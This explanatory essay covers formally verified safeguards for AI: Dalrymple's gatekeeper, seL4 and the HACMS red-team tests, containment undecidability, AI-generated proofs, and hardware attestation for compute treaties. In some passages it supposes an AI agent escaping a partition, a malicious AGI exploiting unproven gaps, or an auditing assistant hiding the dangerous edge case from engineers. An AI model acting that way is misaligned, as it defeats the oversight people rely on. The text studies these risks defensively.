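They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A proof can reach level 9 even if nobody can read it, because a short program can check it. In the other two rows, the top level is a limiting case more than a target. No one expects to write down everything people might want, and a specification that must hold in every possible world can cover very little physical harm.

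The levels can differ within one system. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a very rigorous model of a machine's sensors alongside a looser one of the people around it. This is sensible, but a guarantee that depends on both models is no better than the looser one. The tank's gate has a verifier near the top of its scale, since anyone can check the sum, but the gate still depends entirely on a one-line description of a drain.

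One nearly routine example is an AI that translates a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws, and the world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. A much more ambitious example is a household robot that must clean, fetch things and never harm a person. Its world model has to cover every home layout and whatever the occupants do, and critics doubt that anyone can specify "harm" precisely enough in that setting.

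Dalrymple and colleagues hope some of this work is reusable. A company that tests an AI system thoroughly has to pay for testing again when it builds the next one. With a good specification and an efficient verifier, people could check new systems at a much lower cost. Outsiders could also inspect and dispute the assumptions, which is hard to do when the case for safety rests on a developer's private tests.

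### ARIA's gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, one of the framework's two lead authors, also designed a research programme around these ideas for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the original plan, written before ARIA changed course. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would keep another AI within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

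Dalrymple starts from the weakness of testing. An evaluation covers a finite set of questions, and its results are little help in predicting how the model will respond to others. Expert testers who try to provoke bad behaviour are more inventive, but they can't try everything either, which was also Anderson's complaint about the Air Force's tiger teams. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering an infinite family of starting conditions, which no list of tests can provide.

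For the electricity grid, the workflow would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a blackout. Teams of people audit both.
2. Developers take a powerful general AI model and adapt it into a controller for the grid, choosing training methods that make the controller easier to verify.
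3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification according to the model. If it finds a situation in which the controller fails, the developers can add that situation to the training.
4. A proof checker, which people have formally verified, examines the finished certificate.
5. The people affected by the system take part in deciding whether to deploy it. Once it is running, software compares incoming data with the model and looks for signs that the two have come apart.

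A typical certificate would state that if the grid meets some condition at one moment, the probability of some later condition lies within a certain range. The AI that searches for the certificate can be a black box, as in the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro. Unlike them, Dalrymple keeps a neural network in the finished product and tries to make it verifiable within its surroundings rather than replace it with ordinary code.

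A controller cannot be approved without a proof, but the grid still needs a controller while an AI searches for one. Dalrymple's design therefore includes a backup policy, which takes over when verification of the main controller fails. The backup performs worse but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. It has to be verified in advance so that it can take over without delay.

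In some versions, the verifier would check decisions as the controller makes them. This avoids having to prove in advance that every possible decision is safe, which could take an exponential amount of computation. It works only if the verifier can keep up with the grid.

The revised plan relaxed the standard of proof to allow estimates that converge on the correct answer only as computation grows without limit, provided they include a search for the worst case. Dalrymple places the permitted methods at verifier levels 7 to 9, although he and his colleagues had set the threshold for strong guarantees at 8. The change makes success more likely, but an operator can't tell from a level 7 estimate how far off it might still be when the computation stops.

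### When the drain blocks

The tank still holds 84 litres, and the gate has just accepted an inflow of 8. Then the drain blocks, so nothing flows out and the level rises to 92 litres, 2 above the limit.

The proof was valid, but it relied on a wrong model. It showed that the level could not exceed 90 litres if at least 2 litres drained away, and the checker could not check whether that much would drain. A longer proof or a cleverer AI would have made no difference.

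A more cautious model would have allowed for a blocked drain. The gate would then have accepted at most 6 litres, and the level would have stopped at 90. That caution would restrict this tank's operation only slightly. But the inlet valve might also stick open, and if the model allowed for that, the gate could never open the valve. To get any water, the engineers have to leave some possible failures out of the model, and choosing which ones requires a judgement about the plant that a proof can't replace.

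Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system as it runs. A flow sensor on the drain could detect a blockage before the AI made its next request, and the gate could then stop relying on the 2 litres. If the drain blocked halfway through a step, the sensor might detect it too late to prevent the overflow but in time to prevent a second one. This adds the assumption that the sensor works, since a faulty one would keep indicating that the drain was clear.

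The backup policy here would be to close the inlet. With no water coming in, the level cannot rise even if the drain fails, so this policy is safe in more situations than the main controller, although it supplies no water. It still depends on the valve closing and the tank having no other source. The switch to the backup policy must also happen early enough, because closing the inlet at 92 litres does not lower the level.

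Shutting off is an easy fallback for a tank, but not for a self-driving car. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the car's controller on a busy road would itself be dangerous. The backup has to be a second controller that can bring the car to a safe stop, and it needs its own specification and model of the road. They suggest giving it a more limited specification and weaker assumptions.

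Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proven policy will satisfy its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the drain has at most a one in a thousand chance of blocking at each step, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps, but only about 37% over 1,000. Long deployments therefore need either a very reliable model or regular re-verification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The value of ε has to be estimated from experience with drains, so the guarantee is partly empirical no matter how rigorous the proof is.

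### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro subtitled their 2023 paper "The Only Path To Controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argue for the subtitle's claim in two steps.

Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way and, if malicious, will use it.

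In a finite formal model, if no proof of safety exists, the system is unsafe. If the tank's level and inflow were always whole numbers of litres, someone could list every level the tank can reach. If all of them were 90 or below, the list would be a proof, so if no proof exists, the list must contain a level above 90. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can list them all. A developer who fails to find a proof therefore can't tell from that alone whether the system has a flaw or the search was too weak.

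The second step is that people need to have the proof in hand. Infrastructure might happen to be safe without one, but people would then have to base their decisions on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy. Training a model on human feedback does not meet this standard, because it makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and an attacker can elicit what remains. Testing doesn't either, because it can reveal problems but can't show that there are none. They think a proof-based infrastructure would justify enormous expense, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of about $105 trillion a year.

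This supports a narrower claim than the subtitle. If control means having a mathematical guarantee, then almost by definition only mathematics can supply it. But other approaches need not end badly, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people are very confident is safe. Their objection to evidence also applies to their own proposal, since people learn whether a drain works from sensors and inspections, which an adversary can interfere with. They partly acknowledge this by listing trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

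The 2024 framework, which both men signed, is more modest than the 2023 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues write that their approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. They describe an alternative that extracts an understandable policy from a trained network and proves things about it directly, without a separate world model. This would still end in a proof, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 paper. But they also accept probabilistic guarantees, and they recommend investing in cheaper methods such as testing at the same time, because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. Investing in several methods would make little sense if only one could work.

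Omohundro has since suggested that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes and that more refined rules can follow, which makes the task look more manageable. Some of his examples are properties that programmers already know how to state, such as a program never reading memory outside its allotted area. Others are that machines should not crash into things or injure people. He expects the first provable contracts to be digital versions of rules that people already follow, for example in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

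Coarse rules would make the approach much more practical when, like the tank's 90-litre limit, they set a threshold that people can agree on for a quantity that an instrument can measure. A rule against injuring people is just as short in English but needs a far richer world model. Coarse rules will suffice only if together they cover every route to a catastrophe.

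## Can real-world safety be specified and proved?

Coarse rules help only if people can state them formally and prove that a real system obeys them. Engineers have done this for some important software. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. A fault in the kernel can undo every protection that depends on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a proof that seL4 behaves exactly as its specification requires. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

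### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code for one type of processor. Klein and colleagues described its behaviour at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what the kernel does in response to each request a program can make, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code itself, which is what runs.

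They then proved that the C code *refines* the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. One version refines another if it never does anything the other rules out. To prove this, they paired each state of the more detailed version with a state of the more abstract one, and showed that for every step the detailed version can take, the abstract version has a permitted step to a matching state. People can therefore study the short abstract specification instead of the C code.

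The proof implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no request from a program can subvert it. The proof lets programs above the kernel do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers harmless, faulty and hostile programs. It would also apply to an AI agent running as one of these programs, however intelligent the agent was.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache handling were correct. It covered only a single processor and left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later added proofs that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules correctly. The proof about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, which Thompson showed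 could plant a hidden entrance.

Of the systems discussed so far, seL4 comes closest to Anderson's reference monitor. It is small enough to analyse completely, and the proof rules out tampering by the programs it controls. Whether those programs can bypass it depends on the processor's memory protection, which the proof assumes works correctly.

Klein and colleagues concede that "a cynic" could say the proof only shows that the kernel has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

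The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel itself. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each of the 7,500 lines of C it verified. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the proof's length at roughly 3,500 printed pages.

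### What attackers tried

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the United States military's research funding agency, tested proofs like this one on vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. A "Red Team" of professional attackers tested each version (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The attackers had the source code and design documents but no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

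At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took over the quadcopter in flight because it effectively accepted commands from anyone.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new code was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks, and that the quadcopter would discard any command that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that any valid command that reached the quadcopter would eventually take effect. They couldn't prove that commands would arrive, since an attacker might jam the radio. After another six weeks, the Red Team had failed to break in.

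The next test is more relevant to AI because the attacker started inside the system. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and the other for Linux and an unverified camera application. They set up the helicopter similarly and gave the Red Team full administrator rights over the Linux partition. In six weeks, the Red Team could not break out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's flight. During one flight, their attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

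An untrusted AI agent could run in that partition in place of the Red Team's code. It could not alter the flight software, but it could do harm through its permitted channels, for example by reporting a false target from the camera.

In the final phase, the researchers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a set area. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave that area.

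Anderson's complaint about tiger teams still applies, because six weeks without a break-in is little evidence that the system would survive a seventh. But here the proof covers every software attack within its model, and the Red Team tests whether the model leaves anything out. Neither covers processor flaws, because HACMS put hardware attacks out of scope. The proof assumes the processor works correctly, and an AI better than the Red Team at finding processor flaws would be attacking that assumption.

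Verified software has failed in this way. Fisher and colleagues describe a tool that tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. Its verified middle section had none of the bugs that the tool found in that part of every other compiler.

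### From software to the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs about DNA synthesis machines and drones as well as programs. In 2024 critics objected that no engineered system in the physical world has such a proof. They argued that if the method were practical, examples would already exist, because the proofs would be worth a lot of money even without any danger from AI.

The critics compare the proposal with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to search the software's design for every possible error in response to permitted inputs. This gave them a guarantee about the computer's logic, but not about the parachute, the dust or a defective transistor. The critics cite an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

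Their objection has three parts:

- **Physical systems lack exact models.** To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells.
- **Data about the starting state are incomplete.** Even perfect laws of physics predict nothing without a description of the present. A recent map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.
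- **"Harm" resists definition.** An authentic photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a rule against misinformation can't simply forbid false images.

The third problem arises even with concepts much simpler than harm. Nobody can write a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether it shows a dog. The best available substitute is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. A specification could refer to that network, but people would then have to trust that it identifies dogs correctly, which a proof could not check.

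The first two parts apply most strongly to proofs that try to predict everything. A DNA machine could instead refuse any sequence that was not on an approved list. The proof would then concern only the machine's software and hardware, and would need no model of the human body. Biologists would still have to establish by experiment that the listed sequences were harmless, and the machine would be useless for research on new ones.

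Omohundro replies that he focuses on making infrastructure safe from attack by AI, which means software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to hostile sensors, and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. Engineers would design these systems from the start to be provably secure against a specified class of adversaries. He agrees that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but he expects AI to make such proofs fast and cheap at the same time that stronger adversaries make them necessary.

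He also disputes the claim about physics, arguing that the known laws completely describe matter under everyday conditions and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models based on them. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a bridge from its elementary particles. Engineers rely instead on approximations whose accuracy they learn from experiment, and a proof about the bridge is only as accurate as those approximations.

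The reply works well for the first three items on his list. seL4 already provides part of what he wants for software, and HACMS tested it against people trying to break in. But the original problem remains for the fourth item, because a proof that people can't be manipulated would need a model of people. Protecting a system from attack is also different from proving that it won't harm anything else. A programmer can specify what a program may do to its own files, but a proof that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server would require a description of every other server.

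Secure infrastructure would not contain an AI that built its own infrastructure. Omohundro accepts that an AI hiding there could be a huge problem. He says his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before that happens is the riskiest.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) values formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. The record so far supports him. The strong results concern what software does inside a computer, and there are no comparable results for claims about people, diseases or society.

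### Does undecidability rule out containment?

Better models would not answer an objection from computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, even if people have written perfectly reliable control rules in a precise language.

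By their definition, a system is containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof builds on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. The argument then goes as follows:

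1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless, isolated program T with an input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

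The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A gatekeeper that approves programs only when given a valid proof of safety doesn't need such a checker, because it can refuse any program that hasn't been proved safe. It would refuse the new program in step 2 unless someone proved that T runs forever. The definition of "containable" excludes this option by requiring the strategy to let every harmless program act. Without that requirement, containment is trivially possible, since a gatekeeper could block all harmful programs by refusing every program.

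The theorem does show that a useful gate must reject some harmless programs. For example, a program might test even numbers one after another and open a dam if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If no such number exists, the program is harmless, but the gate must refuse to run it until someone proves this. There are infinitely many harmless programs with no available proof of safety, because if there were only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would turn the gate into the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

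Engineers rarely have to verify an arbitrary program, and as Omohundro points out, they can design their own so that a proof is possible. The proof of the seL4 kernel takes another approach. It covers only what the kernel permits, so it holds for every program that runs on the kernel, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think these restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence. People would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This argument is better than the theorem, but it is about usefulness rather than safety. A gate could safely refuse any plan for controlling an epidemic if the plan lacked a proof,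 though it might then refuse all such plans.

HACMS gives some idea, on a smaller scale, of how much capability is lost. After the first phase, the secure quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between GPS points. The loss of speed can be slight, and in the helicopter's flight test the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. More is lost when developers leave out features because nobody has verified them.

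Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. He describes work in progress showing that even simple forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. Automated provers depend heavily on another NP-complete problem, finding values that make a logical formula true. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 such problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

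### How far has AI cheapened proof?

Developers stop short of proof because of the work it takes. Hazmat, an open-source tool for containing AI coding agents, runs an agent in a separate account on the user's computer, where it can access a chosen project folder but not the user's keys or passwords. Hazmat's developers described this design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system should behave, and checked it by machine. But Help Net Security's *Hazmat* points out that the program people install is separate from the design and has its own bugs.

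Hazmat has no proof that its program does what its design requires, like the one that connected seL4's specifications to its C code. The installed program could therefore expose a folder that the design protects, even if the design is sound. Users can run a demonstration in which the agent's account fails to read a private key, but that tests only one case.

That step has required a lot of work in every project that took it. The table gives the figures that Fisher and colleagues collected for some verified systems. All of them except seL4 and CompCert were research prototypes.

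| System | Size | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 person-years |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt sandbox checker | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 person-years |

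seL4 has since become a standard test for AI provers. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), an earlier project had reached a best success rate of 27.06% on 340 of its theorems. The paper's own system, AutoReal-Prover, proved 341 of 660 theorems in February 2026, or 51.67%. The two samples differ, so the gap between these figures is only a rough measure of progress. AutoReal-Prover did about as well on other verification projects, with 53.88% overall.

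General-purpose models did not automatically have this skill. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that human experts prove in three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 recognised the context but failed to produce a valid proof. This was a single example, and stronger models have appeared since. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than procedures designed specifically for finding proofs. The paper also criticised earlier benchmarks for leaving out programs that run several tasks at once in shared memory, which are among the hardest to verify.

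Success rates can be much higher on a narrow task. *IsabeLLM* (2026) tested AI models on 16 lemmas (intermediate results) about a consensus protocol, which a network of computers uses to reach agreement. Across ten attempts at each lemma, the best model succeeded 94.4% of the time and another succeeded 87.5% of the time.

These percentages do not translate directly into person-years, because an AI that proves half of a project's theorems may leave the half that takes most of the work. The tests also give the AI a statement to prove, whereas seL4's developers had to discover many of the statements themselves. Their proof depends on more than 150 *invariants*, facts about the kernel that remain true while it runs. Establishing these took about 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof. seL4's proofs are also public, so a model's training data may have included some of them.

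A proof also has to fit the rest of the project. *PROMISE* (2026) counts a seL4 theorem as solved only if the whole theory containing it still passes Isabelle, the proof checker that seL4's developers used. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code implemented and verified published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but sometimes every piece passed separately while the complete program failed. A person reviewed what the AI was trying to prove and gave it strategic direction, which mattered most when the approach had to change.

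AI now does much of the work of writing proofs, but people still choose what to prove. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes this same division of work. It assumes that AI has made code easy to produce and that human review is now the bottleneck, and it claims that engineers no longer need to inspect the code or how the proof was constructed. That is reasonable if the checker is sound and the specification is right.

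A specification can be too narrow, which makes the proof look stronger than it is. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a system that saves human effort by deriving specifications from existing test programs. Each test program calls the software's functions in one order, so the resulting proof covers only that order. For example, if a library has functions to open, read and close a file, a proof for that order doesn't cover a program that tries to read the file after closing it. *Pre-QED* instead tries to specify every legal way of using the software.

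The gap is wider for AI agents than for file libraries because people instruct agents in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, finds that some monitors can check a rule in milliseconds while the agent runs. It lists translating instructions into formal terms and scaling the methods to larger systems among the open problems.

### ARIA's toolkit and the people who audit it

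ARIA has rebuilt its Safeguarded AI programme around this shift in costs. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, published in May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce verified software and models. The programme focuses initially on cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the approach is possible in principle, but notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

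The toolkit would use a common mathematical language to describe systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A shared database would hold the models, specifications and proofs, and could reject new entries without a valid proof. Many agents could then work in parallel and build on one another's results without needing to trust one another.

Nobody may be able to find a conventional proof that a system such as a power grid controlled by a neural network is safe. Ammann's thesis proposes *certificates*, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that the system is safe. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which is somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step takes the ball downhill, it can never climb over the rim.

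Suppose a controller has to keep a grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of its target. Let x be the deviation from the target, and let V(x) = x², so V is 0.25 at the edge of the permitted range. If no single step from a permitted state increases V, a grid that starts within the range can't leave it. A safety proof therefore only has to cover one step from every permitted state, rather than the controller's decisions over the next year.

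A real grid has too many interacting quantities for people to write such a function by hand, so an AI would train a neural network to serve as V. A small, trusted program would then check the condition for every permitted state.

As with other machine-checked proofs, people don't have to trust the AI that found the certificate, but they do have to trust the specification and the model of the grid. If the specification limits frequency but not voltage, even a valid certificate doesn't rule out a surge that burns out equipment. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people must understand and audit these carefully.

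Specifications are hard to audit because nothing in the text shows that a rule is missing. ARIA wants tools that search for edge cases, expose hidden assumptions and show people examples of behaviour that a specification would allow. An engineer would notice a missing voltage rule much sooner in a simulation of a grid running at the right frequency but a dangerous voltage than in pages of logic. The thesis also proposes a kind of specification that compares the probability of harm with what it would be if the system did nothing. This avoids blaming the controller for storm damage, but people still have to define harm and model the world without the controller.

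Some of these decisions aren't technical. Setting a limit on the chance of a blackout requires judging how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and a hospital and an aluminium smelter may disagree. ARIA is funding work on how the affected groups could agree on such limits, and on how an outsider, such as a regulator, could be sure that a proof refers to the system actually in use.

Helping with the audit requires a more trustworthy AI than finding the proofs does, because a checker can catch a false proof but there is none for detecting that an assistant has shown the engineers a hundred harmless edge cases and left out the dangerous one. Ammann acknowledges that how much people can gain from AI in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

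## What can trusted hardware prove or enforce?

A proof about a grid controller protects the grid only if the control room runs the software the proof describes. A visiting regulator cannot tell which program is running by looking at the screen, because that program controls what the screen shows. Attestation addresses this with a chip that records which software the machine starts and signs the record with a key the software cannot read.

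### Attestation, step by step

In the earlier example, a company wants to run a valuable AI model on a rented server. It has approved three programs: the firmware (low-level code that starts the machine), an operating system, and the program that runs the model. The company sends the model encrypted and will release the decryption key only to a server that has started exactly these three programs.

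1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key inside it. Software can ask the chip to sign something with this key but cannot read the key. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so outsiders can recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, a small piece of permanent code runs first. Before starting the firmware, it calculates the firmware's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the program changes, and records it in the chip. The firmware does the same for the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the program that runs the model.
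3. The company sends the server a random number. The chip signs a report containing the recorded measurements and this number, so the server's owner cannot reuse a report from an earlier start.
4. The company checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with its approved list. If they match, it sends the key.

The order in step 2 matters because the permanent code records the firmware before the firmware runs. Hostile firmware controls everything that starts after it and could record false measurements for those programs, but it can't erase its own entry. The chip keeps a single value r, and for each new measurement m it replaces r with H(r, m), the hash of the two together. Software can add measurements, but it has no practical way to set r to a value that omits an earlier one.

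A related mechanism, *secure boot*, blocks unapproved code on the machine itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a device with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Some devices also reject outdated versions, because an old version can have a valid signature but contain a flaw that attackers have since discovered. Secure boot lets the manufacturer decide what may run, rather than leaving that decision to whoever receives an attestation report.

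A valid report shows that a genuine chip recorded the three approved programs when the server started, but not that those programs are safe. The company may have approved an operating system with an undiscovered security flaw, and that operating system has the same hash every time. If an attacker exploits the flaw an hour after the server starts, the server behaves differently but its measurements stay the same. The company could also have the server measure the model file, which would establish which model is running but not how it will behave.

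Attestation is more useful when combined with a proof. If the approved list contains the hash of a verified kernel such as seL4, the attestation report connects the kernel's proof to a particular machine. Attestation still gives no information about machines that nobody checks, so a developer could keep a second data centre for work it wants to hide.

The report is also only as trustworthy as the chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that physical attacks can defeat secure boot on devices whose designers assumed the chip would run its checks correctly under any physical conditions. Some devices have protections against such attacks, but Petrie and Aarne would also seal the chip in an enclosure that responds to tampering.

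### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The company in the example is protecting its model from the server's owner. A government might instead want to check on the owner, for example to confirm that a rival state's data centre is not training a more powerful model than a treaty allows. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will hesitate to restrict their own AI work without credible evidence that their competitors are doing the same. Thorough inspections would expose technical secrets, and there may be no inspector that every side trusts.

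Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (*flexHEG*), is to build a substitute for the inspector into the hardware. It began as an idea of Dalrymple's, and ARIA commissioned it. It has two main parts. The *guarantee processor* sits between an AI chip and everything else, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can check claims about the chip's work, sign statements about that work and encrypt what leaves the chip. The *secure enclosure* surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets inside, including the key for signing statements. It can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

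How strong the enclosure must be depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is about past work, the enclosure only has to ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices without leaving traces, because inspectors will then know which claims to distrust. To support a promise about future work, it has to disable the chip before anyone can get around the guarantee processor, because traces would not stop a state that has decided to break a treaty openly. The tamper response works independently of that processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a state that bought the chips might be giving its rivals a way to destroy its data centres.

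"Flexible" means that the rules can be changed. The chip's owner alone might set them, or a group of states might have to agree on them. An update takes effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it, and it can change who has to approve later updates, much like Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contract. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but it would give the approving parties a great deal of power, because a deadlock among them would eventually stop every chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the baseline rules could include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would limit the damage from a deadlock.

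Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Option | What changes | Time | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, with attestation | Among the fastest | People can modify or replace software easily, so it relies on the limited protections already in the hardware |
| Firmware | Signed updates to components already on the chip or its circuit board | Among the fastest, but the components' makers must help | Harder to replace than software, but not fully resistant to physical attack, and hard for outsiders to audit |
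| Retrofitted hardware | An added guarantee processor or a replacement network component, ideally in an enclosure | Faster than integrated hardware | Easier to separate from the AI chip, and needs a closely watched supply chain |
| Integrated hardware | A guarantee processor in the AI chip or on its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years | Strongest, though auditors will struggle if the parts are spread throughout the chip |

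The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding the changes to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. They also draw on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which suggests that chips become useless for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. On these estimates, a manufacturer that started in October 2026 would complete the transition between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

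This fits badly with the paper's goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. It also explains the interest in retrofits. One candidate is the network interface controller, the component that connects an AI chip to the network. Petrie and Aarne describe an "interlock" design in which a guarantee processor takes this position, so all traffic passes through it and nobody has to trust the AI chip's internal workings. A third party might be able to build it without the chip's manufacturer. For traffic leaving the chip, this comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked, although the guarantee processor still has to infer from the traffic what the chip is doing inside.

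A firmware update could provide a weaker guarantee without any new hardware. To keep working, the updated chip would need occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator, who would grant it only after seeing evidence that recent use had followed the rules.

Petrie and Aarne also guess how much extra cost buyers would tolerate: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if there is high-level support for it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Simple rules would still be useful, but weak security would be a more serious compromise because the design is meant to withstand states determined to defeat it.

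### Metering a compute cap

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer has 10,000 AI chips that can each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they reach the cap after 10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

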